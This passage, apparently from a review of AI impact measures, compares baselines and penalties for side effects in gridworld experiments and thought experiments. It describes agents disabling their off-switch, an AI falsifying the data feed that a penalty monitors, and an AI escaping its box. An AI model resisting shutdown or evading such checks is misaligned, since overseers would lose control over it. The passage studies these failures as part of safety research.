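The DeepMind columns show the usual pattern, with some exceptions. Offsetting appeared mainly with discounted measures, which also penalize the agent when a state takes longer to reach. One crude measure, which depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, passed the sushi test even with the starting state as the baseline. It passed only because the moving belt had already made the starting state unreachable, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

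These are early proofs of concept. The researchers built each grid to bring out one incentive, and in the 2018 tests they calculated the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. The two teams' agreement is reassuring, though Turner and colleagues borrowed the vase test from DeepMind. The experiments show that simple learners and planners find these loopholes, but not how often the loopholes would matter in an office or a power station, where one agent may face several at once.

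### Offsetting that people want

After these results, stepwise inaction looked like the best of the three baselines. But Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers, argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) that stepwise inaction prevents all offsetting, including offsetting that people would want.

In her example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and from then on the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. An agent that compared the house with how it would be if the agent had never left would be penalized for the broken vase,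 so it would have a reason to go back and close the door.

In a second example, an agent drives a car that starts from rest and accelerates along a straight road toward a pedestrian crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means rolling through a red light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent would probably be penalized again for stopping. A capable agent could also deliberately exploit the shifting default by spreading a large change over many steps.

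The door and conveyor belt examples call for opposite behaviour, although in both the agent would be undoing something it did. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by how each change relates to the task. Opening the door is a means to completing the task, so the agent should clean up the unwanted effects of opening it. The vase's survival on the conveyor belt is a consequence of completing the task, and usually the reason for setting it, so the agent should leave the vase intact. None of the three baselines contains the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

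In both the post and the 2020 paper, Krakovna prefers to return to the baseline of inaction since the start and rely more on the task reward. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, not just once for the rescue. In the earlier arithmetic, if each such step brings a reward of $r$ and a penalty of $\lambda$, the agent does better by keeping the vase whenever $r > \lambda$. She argues that this is a reasonable demand on designers, since specifying a task includes specifying which results should last.

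Lindner and colleagues make three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of preserving that work. Second, many tasks have no point of completion and give reward throughout. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. The third objection is the most serious for lock-in. An objective that rewards the agent for every step an outcome survives is the same kind as the earlier one that gave it a point for every year. Using such an objective to prevent offsetting could therefore bring back the incentive that the impact penalty was meant to restrain.

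Vika also offers a compromise for tasks that give a reward only on completion, in which the designer restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline starts with the vase already off the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for keeping it there. On the way to the store, the agent has not yet received a reward, so the baseline still starts inside the house and the agent has a reason to close the door. The designer still needs rollouts at each restart, because otherwise the new baseline would include delayed harm. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would also restart at every step, and the scheme would become stepwise inaction, with all its faults.

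Naiff and Goel suggest a time window instead. The agent plans several steps together and compares the plan with doing nothing for the same period. It would then have a reason to close the door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did a year ago. People make decisions based on how things are, so undoing an old change could hurt them more than leaving it. The window has to be long enough to include the delayed harm and short enough to exclude those decisions, and for some actions no length does both.

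### When doing nothing is dangerous

All inaction baselines treat doing nothing as a sensible default. That is plausible for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if the driver does nothing. Stepwise inaction has this problem at every moment of the journey. Inaction since the start avoids it if the car begins parked, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

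A dangerous default distorts the penalty in two ways. First, the agent receives no penalty for harm that would happen anyway. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome is a wreck. Second, if the penalty counts every difference from the default, the agent is penalized for keeping the car on the road. With a strong enough penalty, crashing could then score better than driving safely.

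The obvious fix is to replace the no-op with a safe policy, such as one that smoothly follows a winding road. But designers have to create such a policy for each task, which loses much of the appeal of a general penalty. Turner suggested in a comment on Vika's post that designers could train a simpler, less capable policy and use its behaviour as the default. The baseline would then be close to the reference policy of a divergence penalty.

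Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should represent a policy that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues argue that it should only represent what happens by default, however bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. On their view, if someone dies while an agent is switched off, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This fits the sushi belt example, where the agent is a bystander. The motorway example supports Lindner and colleagues' view, because someone has put the agent in charge of the car and the agent's inaction is a cause of the crash. Many of the jobs people would give to a capable AI system, such as running a power grid, are more like the motorway example than the sushi belt.

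### Knowing what would have happened

Even a well-chosen default helps only if the agent can work out what would have happened under it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that a baseline of inaction since the start avoids interference when combined with their measure of future tasks, but only in a deterministic world, where the same actions always lead to the same result. In their sushi tests, an agent rewarded only for keeping future tasks possible took the dish once per episode, but never did so when they added the baseline. A version that approximated the reward with a neural network, and so could scale to larger worlds, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

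Chance makes the comparison with a baseline harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the others. To do this, it would have to distinguish the two cases. In a simulator, researchers can fix the random seed and run the same world again without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

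Lindner and colleagues consider comparing probabilities instead, an idea that goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein. The penalty would measure how much the agent's actions change the probability of each state, averaged over everything else that might happen. This helps in chaotic environments, where any movement eventually changes the weather, so every action seems to have an enormous impact when compared with a single history. A designer who used a single history would have to choose between a penalty so strong that the agent never acts and one too weak to prevent real harm. But averaging can hide harm that the agent causes. If visitors would otherwise break the vase 10% of the time, an agent could always protect it from them and then break it itself 10% of the time without changing the probability that it ends up broken.

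Lindner and colleagues also propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which things affect which others. For a task with a definite goal, everything downstream of the goal in the graph counts as a consequence of success. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo its other effects, so it would close the front door but would not put the vase back on the belt. This is the most direct answer to the offsetting problem, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state. The graph would also have to include people's reactions. If a company had not switched on one agent, it might well have switched on another, and a baseline in which nobody did anything would then be unrealistic.

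Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues in 2019. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* returns to the world in which nobody deploys the agent, but uses it to judge results, calling an agent's performance detrimental if people would have been better off, on average, without the agent. That world is a demanding standard because people have shaped it to suit themselves and evolved to need things that the Earth provides, such as oxygen. Using the baseline only to judge results avoids the incentives to interfere and offset, since the agent is not rewarded for staying close to it. However, it leaves open what reward would lead the agent to meet the standard.

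## Measuring change in the world as a whole

After choosing a baseline, a designer chooses a deviation measure. The most literal proposal compares the whole world with the AI switched on to the world as it would be if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein worked out this proposal in detail, including ways to let the AI do something useful despite the penalty.

### Two predicted worlds

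In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, $U = u - \mu R$, the penalty $R$, weighted by $\mu$, is the difference between the world with the AI on and the world with it off. To calculate $R$, the AI has to predict the world in which it is off. But an AI that knows it is running could give that world a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start-up signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI predicts the future given $X$, the event that the signal gets through, and given $\neg X$, the event that it does not. The designers can make $\neg X$ as unlikely as they wish, because the prediction given $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

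The proposal also puts the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is running. If people could tell it was running, they might react, and their reactions would count as impact before the AI had decided anything.

One problem with this baseline is that designers whose signal failed would probably try again. The world given $\neg X$ would then soon contain the same AI, and the comparison would show little difference whatever the AI did. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a similar problem with two AIs that back each other up. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each calculates that its own impact is close to zero, although together they might transform the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making AIs indifferent to whether other AIs exist, but they admit that this is only a patch.

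### Billions of coarse variables

At the level of atoms, every act eventually changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions of these, if not billions. Two worlds that match on every variable count as the same. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

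$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Suppose the only variable is whether a stock index ends the year up, flat or down, and the AI assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if it is off. If it filters some spam and the probabilities become 0.30, 0.41 and 0.29, then $R$ is 0.01. If it corners the market and they become 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, $R$ is 0.65.

The list only has to contain enough variables that no AI could gain great power without changing some of them. The variables don't have to measure anything people value, so "the Shanghai closing numbers" can simply mean the signal on a certain wire. The designer does have to leave out anything closely tied to the AI itself, such as its own electricity use, which would immediately reveal whether it was on. The whole county's electricity use might vary enough to hide the AI's share.

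Armstrong and Levinstein do not weight the variables. A designer could instead weight each variable and add up the deviations, but the right weights depend on the penalty's purpose. The temperature of Venus should have almost no weight in a penalty on ordinary side effects, but a large weight in one meant to contain an extremely powerful system.

Without weights, the formula works badly for long lists of variables. Take 100 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low. Each of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible combinations has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. If an AI took control of 50 variables, the probability of the most likely combinations would rise only to about $10^{-15}$, so $R$ would stay close to zero. It would approach 1 only if the AI controlled nearly all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula, and one option is to add up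 the differences over all combinations. But a sum can be too sensitive. If the AI moved each of a million such variables from a 50% to a 50.1% chance of being high, the sum would reach about two-thirds of its maximum.

$R$ also has an upper limit, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the penalty to keep growing with the impact, but once an AI had pushed $R$ close to 1, further damage would add almost nothing to the penalty. The designer would have to make $\mu$ large enough that pushing $R$ that high was never worthwhile for the AI.

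Coarse variables can also hide a disaster. In his earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong conceded that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every country's GDP and the number of cat pictures people view about where they would have been. More plausibly, it could tamper with the systems that report those numbers. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI in control of the world could set the variables as it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control. They hope that each added variable makes evasion harder, since the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once. That seems reasonable if the AI would have to manage a billion separate facts, but if those facts all reach it through one data feed, it may only have to falsify the feed.

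Armstrong and Levinstein sketch some alternatives to the list. One takes many different utility functions and checks whether knowing that the AI is on changes the expected value of any of them. Another treats impact as detectability. If no record survives of a particular inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, an AI's impact would be low if an investigator needed a large share of all the evidence available 50 years later to tell whether anyone had switched it on. A third compares only the general shape of the two probability distributions, such as their means and variances. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that two distributions can have the same shape even if one of them describes a world rebuilt around the AI's goal.

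### KL divergence between the two worlds

KL divergence is the obvious way to compare two whole distributions. Over the coarse variables, the penalty would be

$$R = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(V \mid X)\,\|\,P(V \mid \neg X)\big)$$

In the stock-index example, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats for filtering spam and 0.97 nats for cornering the market. This measure also works better for long lists of variables, because the divergences of independent variables add up. Seizing 50 of the 100 variables gives a divergence of about 35 nats, while shifting each of a million variables by a tenth of a percentage point gives about 2.

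Armstrong and Levinstein rejected this measure because the divergence between complete worlds is always infinite. Using coarse variables avoids this problem as long as none of them records whether the AI is on. But the divergence is still infinite if the AI makes possible any combination of values that could not have occurred without it. If the AI was built to find a cure, finding it might produce such a combination.

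Very small probabilities given $\neg X$ are a related worry, because the formula divides by them. Arbital describes a penalty someone wrote on a whiteboard, a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny chances of an enormous penalty. The logarithm in KL divergence makes this problem much milder. An outcome with a probability of one in a million given $X$ and $10^{-100}$ given $\neg X$ adds only about 0.0002 nats to the divergence.

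A deeper problem is that KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. If an AI raises the chance of a nuclear war from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is about 0.014 nats. If it raises the chance that a café runs out of apricots from 50% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, roughly 26 times as large.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying divergences that cannot become infinite, such as bounded Bregman divergences, though any bounded measure has a ceiling like the one above. Lindner and colleagues also suggested comparing probabilities, but as of 2021 they knew of nobody who had built an impact penalty this way.

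### Chaotic consequences

Small acts can have very large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason the voter votes for Alice, who wins. They argue that the choice of breakfast should not count as high impact, because the election was so close that any small event could have decided it.

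Whether a change in where hurricanes strike counts as impact depends on the order of the calculation. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong has the AI estimate the probability of each outcome with and without itself, then subtract. A hurricane in a given place is about equally likely either way, so the difference is close to zero. If the AI instead estimated how far the two actual histories would diverge, the estimate would include some hurricane striking somewhere else, and every act would seem to have a huge impact.

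Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated in the comments whether this solves the problem. Yudkowsky imagined a question-answering AI whose answer makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way most like a hurricane.

Christiano replied that the AI could not know the sneeze had this effect. He compared predicting the hurricane to predicting whether the number of events that occur, out of a million possible ones, is odd. Any one event can reverse the result, but knowing whether it occurred barely helps to predict the result without nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Even with only 1,000 other events and 99% confidence about each, the probability of an odd total stays within one billionth of 50%.

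Another commenter, wedrifid, then gave an example in which someone asks the AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer amounts to a mathematical proof, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The AI could foresee roughly how people would use the answer, and refusing to reply would reveal that the question mattered. Christiano's argument is convincing for physical chaos such as the weather, but it helps little when large effects come about through people whose behaviour a capable AI can predict.

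Christiano's fallback was to measure impact only outside the box and only during the next hour. After 30 minutes, everything in the box except the stored answer would be destroyed, and the answer would be read once the hour was over. Yudkowsky objected that such a scheme would get its safety from the time limit and from destroying the computer, and that the impact measure would add nothing.

Better prediction makes the difficulty worse. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a very accurate model of physics would expect large consequences from nearly everything it did. Designers can't just make the agent worse at predicting, because it also needs prediction to avoid harm. The problem matters most when ordinary actions, such as moving around, have chaotic effects. If only firing a weapon has such effects, the penalty prevents little useful work. Coarse variables help only to a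 limited extent, because the weather is a coarse variable and an advanced system might revise its own description of the world.

Once every act seems to have the maximum impact, the AI's behavior depends on how the penalty treats inaction. If inaction incurs no penalty, a capped task reward may never outweigh the penalty for acting, and the AI stays idle. If even inaction incurs the maximum, perhaps because the running computer disturbs the air, the penalty is the same for every option and no longer affects the choice. As Arbital describes it, the AI will move all the atoms in the atmosphere anyway, so it may as well send them where they are useful. An AI might seem restrained in training, when its model of the world contains few causal links, and lose that restraint as the model improves.

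Arbital also objects that a penalty on foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Comparing probabilities partly answers this objection, because the expected number of deaths would rise even if the AI could not identify the victims.

### Letting a wanted effect through

People switch on an AI because they want it to change something, but there may be no value of $\mu$ low enough for the AI to be useful and high enough for it to be safe. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the mere news that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy or later AI research. They therefore build exceptions into the penalty.

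The simplest exempts one message, $O$. If the AI is off, another device in the box sends a random message, so that any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty becomes

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|$$

The penalty compares a world in which the AI sent the message $O$ with one in which the same message was produced by chance. This gives the AI a reason not to influence the world except through the message, but it does not limit the harm the message itself can do.

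A safer version of the penalty exempts a particular result. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, or a random selector does if the AI is off. If the chosen stock has beaten all the others a year later, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners make this announcement, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. The AI can therefore make success much more likely without being penalized for it, but the world that follows should look like one in which the random selector happened to pick the best stock.

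Achieving larger effects takes more than one AI. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. One AI, also named Alice, calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only the unlikely worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss because it lacks the other coordinate, so each AI can supply its own without expecting much impact. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. Each would then have to act on an assumption it could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become unpredictable.

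Armstrong and Levinstein also consider letting such an AI write a general rule of low impact for a robot to follow once other AIs are on. But a rule such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in the world the AI cares about, where the other AI is off. People can tell that this rule is perverse, but defining what makes it perverse is hard. Armstrong and Levinstein do not claim to have fixed every such problem. They warn that people stop patching a design when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

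All these exceptions require someone to decide which effects to allow. An AI that cures cancer will also reduce hospitals' incomes and increase the world's population. If the penalty covers these effects, the AI has a reason to kill enough people to keep the death rate steady. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the cure, the AI incurs no penalty for a cure that copies itself and consumes the biosphere. Arbital considers exempting only the consequences shared by most ways of doing the task. But if most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant released some radioactivity, people would still want the AI to prevent the release.

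### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

A general penalty was meant to let designers measure impact without first working out what people value. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP in May 2021 that this is "probably not possible" if the measure is to be useful. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, and repeated an example from Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it was special in some way, and the two cases can be distinguished only with information about people's preferences.

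Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 1 kg of poison an hour, another releases 5 kg of harmless oxygen, and each earns a reward of 10, then with a penalty of $\lambda$ per kilogram the AI receives $10 - \lambda$ from the first and $10 - 5\lambda$ from the second. It chooses the poison at any positive $\lambda$ below 10 and shuts the plant at any higher value, so no value of $\lambda$ leads it to choose the oxygen. The same penalty would discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

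Critics of impact measures argue that any such measure depends on human values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful. The third outcome is easy to produce. If the task reward never exceeds 1, a penalty of 2 on everything except inaction needs no information about values and prevents all harm that the AI's actions could cause, because the AI never acts.

Naiff and Goel use an argument of Armstrong's to show how an impact measure can miss a catastrophe. An AI calculates that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the measure counts how much mass ends up somewhere else, killing everyone on Earth would add very little by comparison. A measure that ignores orbits avoids this problem, but only because its designer knew that people care more about human lives than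 about orbits.

Defenders reply that nobody has given an example of a real catastrophe with a small objective impact, since catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue almost any goal. This suggests measuring options instead of physical states, as later proposals do. An AI that runs simulations full of suffering is a possible counterexample, because it might change very little outside its own computer, but defenders treat this as a separate problem. The chemical plant example shows that the trilemma applies to a simple physical measure even in an ordinary job, though the trilemma is not a proof.

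### Partial neutrality

An impact measure could contain some information about values and still be useful if it needed much less than a full account of what people want. Krakovna told AXRP that designers could put preferences into the way the AI represents the world, or into the weights on different options. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. It might at least be easier to inspect, because the part of the reward that encourages restraint would be separate from the rest.

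Naiff and Goel are more hopeful, because people may agree about impact even when they disagree about values. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a major event. A rough measure can also use proxies. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but if it vanished, many things they do care about would change. And designers can be cautious and count an act as impactful if anyone considers it so. However, if that rule were applied to billions of people, an AI could do very little, which is the last horn of the trilemma.

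Another option is to let the AI predict people's judgements. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Low impact* describes an agent that avoids any change it expects people would call problematic if asked. If the agent predicts badly, it may be uncertain about many changes and could respond by avoiding them. Even a crude measure of change could help people supervise an AI. Arbital suggests using one to sort a plan's effects by size so that the AI's operators can check the largest.

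### Preferences in the state of the world

The AI may be able to infer some of the missing information from how people have arranged their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues treat a room full of unbroken vases as evidence that whoever lives there cares about vases.

Suppose a person who does not care about a vase has a 5% chance of breaking it each day, and a person who cares has a 0.1% chance. The vase would survive 100 days about 0.6% of the time with the first person and 90% of the time with the second. An intact vase is therefore about 150 times as likely if the person cares. A worn carpet may be equally likely either way, in which case it is not evidence of what the person cares about.

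The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for whole histories. It assumes that a person, again named Alice, acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. She chooses nearly at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best when it is much better. For each possible set of reward weights $\theta$, RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended in the state the robot finds, $s_0$, and it picks the weights that make this state most likely:

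$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta \, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The robot then maximises $\theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ holds the weights the designer specified. Because $\lambda$ multiplies the task reward, a smaller $\lambda$ makes the robot more cautious.

Shah and colleagues used small gridworlds to compare RLSP with two penalties. One penalises any change in a list of features, and the other, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

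| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train keeps moving | Breaks the train to stop it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Alice has been picking apples, and the robot has no task | Does nothing | Picks no apples | Picks apples |
| The train needs a battery, which the task does not mention | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Brings a battery |
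| A vase stands far from Alice's usual route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The battery test is the most relevant to the dispute over neutrality. Putting a battery in the train uses the battery up, so both penalties discourage it. RLSP infers from the running train and the missing battery that Alice thinks running the train is worth using up a battery. But RLSP can also infer too much, as in the apple test, where the robot takes on a job nobody gave it. Shah and colleagues are not sure that designers would want that.

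The assumed length of Alice's history also matters. If the robot assumes too long a history, it still tends to learn what to leave alone, because the vase would have survived for longer. But it learns less about her goals, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want apples very much.

These tests are proofs of concept. The researchers wrote the features by hand and gave the robot an exact model of how its world works. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and used a learned model to simulate backwards from the state the robot finds. The paper still concludes that this evidence cannot completely replace information from people about the reward.

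A more basic limit is that RLSP can infer that people want something preserved only if they could have changed it. RLSP breaks the vase because Alice had no reason to go near it, so its survival gave the robot no evidence about whether she cared. When the researchers had the robot consider every place where she might have started, some of her possible routes went past the vase, and the robot learned to avoid it. This would not have worked if Alice had been unable to break the vase. Shah and colleagues mention that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. They add that this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. It would certainly matter for lock-in, because nobody so far has had the power to settle the world's future for good. RLSP would therefore not treat the fact that the future is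 still open as evidence that people want it to stay open.

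## Measuring lost options: reachable states and future tasks

Designers who want to keep future options open can penalize the agent for making states of the world unreachable. They then don't need a list of coarse variables, but the agent has to work out which states it can still reach and which it could have reached under the baseline.

### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

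$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. The more steps the best policy needs, the lower the reachability, and if no policy ever gets there, it is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering, and reachability is simply the highest probability of ever arriving.

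The simplest penalty of this kind is unreachability, which measures how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;b_t)=1-R(s_t;b_t)$$

Without discounting, unreachability penalises only irreversible changes. Discounting extends the penalty to damage that the agent could repair. If gluing a broken vase takes 50 steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the reachability of the intact vase falls to 0.61, so the penalty is 0.39. Researchers had already used the reachability of the starting state as a constraint in safe exploration, the problem of preventing accidents while an agent is learning.

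Unreachability does not reflect how much damage the agent does. Any irreversible change raises it to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. This matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent making an omelette incurs the full penalty when it breaks the first egg, and setting the kitchen on fire afterwards adds nothing. A stepwise baseline adds a penalty for the fire, but it is no larger than the penalty for breaking another egg.

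### Counting every state

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy, relative reachability, looks at every state in the world instead of just one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(b_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

For each of the $|\mathcal S|$ possible states, the formula compares how reachable the state is now with how reachable it would be under the baseline. It ignores gains and averages the losses.

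Suppose a room contains three vases that nobody can repair. Each is either intact or broken, so the room has eight possible states. While all three vases are intact, the agent can reach all eight states, because it can break any combination of vases. Each vase it breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. Without discounting, and with a baseline in which the vases stay intact, the penalties are as follows.

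| Vases broken | Combinations still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

More damage now brings a larger penalty, but each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. If $\lambda$ is 1 and each vase counts once, when it breaks, the robot that would lose 0.018 by walking round a vase would do so to spare any of the first five, since even the fifth would add 0.031 to the penalty. It would break the sixth, because that adds only 0.016, which is less than the detour would lose.

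The penalty for breaking the first vase is 0.5 however many vases the room contains, and the total can never exceed 1. So in this model, the penalty for destroying everything is at most twice the penalty for breaking one vase. This is a serious weakness in a penalty meant to prevent catastrophes, and a designer would have to account for it when setting $\lambda$.

The numbers also depend on how the designer describes the world. If a vase could stand in any of nine places, it would have ten possible conditions, counting broken as one, and breaking it would remove 90% of the combinations instead of half. Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too. Weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, might help. Krakovna and colleagues also note that reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for other drawbacks of reaching it, so a state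 one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would lose the agent a great deal of reward.

Empowerment, an older measure, roughly totals an agent's options instead of making this comparison. It estimates how much control the agent's actions give it over the future. The total can stay the same when an agent loses some options and gains others. If an agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt and put a vase there, it would lose the vase and keep the sushi, and its empowerment might not change. Relative reachability would still count the loss of every state with an intact vase.

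### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can later push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box, so the agent cannot restore the starting position after either route.

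Unreachability is therefore 1 on either route, so the agent has no reason to take the longer, safe one. On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the agent takes the safe route, unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of goals, scored close to 1 with all three.

Krakovna conceded on AXRP that one could call the unreachable starting position an artefact of this toy world, but she thinks it reflects something real because irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner cannot move at all.

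The researchers tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score that reflected what the designers wanted, which the agent never saw. Unreachability therefore failed even at its best strength. The success of the other two penalties is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a suitable strength existed, and a designer in a new environment would have no such score to help find it.

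### Value-difference measures

Relative reachability and attainable utility belong to a family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s_t;b_t)=\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b_t)-V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is how much of $x$ the agent could get from state $s$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ turns each difference into a penalty. Relative reachability uses states as sources, equal weights, and $f(d)=\max(d,0)$, so it penalizes only losses. Attainable utility uses arbitrary reward functions as sources and $f(d)=|d|$, so it penalizes gains as well. A designer can combine either kind of source with either $f$.

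The choice of $f$ affects whether an agent accepts being shut down. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an agent could disable its off-switch to reach its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the agent disabled the switch under both measures if only losses counted, and left it alone if gains counted too. An agent that stays on has more options than one that has been shut down, and a measure that ignores gains does not penalize those extra options.

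Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages an agent from creating new options that people would welcome. In the conveyor-belt test, this penalty led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt even without discounting. The shutdown result did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### Future tasks

Relative reachability began as an intuition tested on examples. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues looked for a reason behind it and concluded that side effects matter because people may want other things done later in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it for a dinner party. By this reasoning, breaking the vase would not matter if no task ever followed the current one.

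They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for still being able to do possible later tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$, and each task is to reach some goal state. $V_i^*(s)$ measures how reachable that state is from $s$, and $\beta$ is the weight on later tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is like a 1% chance of a new task arriving at each step. In the experiments, all goal states were equally likely. If the only possible task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reduce to a reward for reversibility.

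On its own, this reward encourages interference, as in the sushi restaurant. If the agent holds on to the dish, it can still bring about either state later, eaten or uneaten. Krakovna and colleagues show that interfering pays in such a case whenever

$$F(\text{uneaten})>(1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent does better by taking the dish unless later tasks are at least 100 times as likely to require eaten sushi as uneaten sushi.

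The correction uses an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has been working. Both then set out for the same goal state, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have arrived:

$$V_i^*(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

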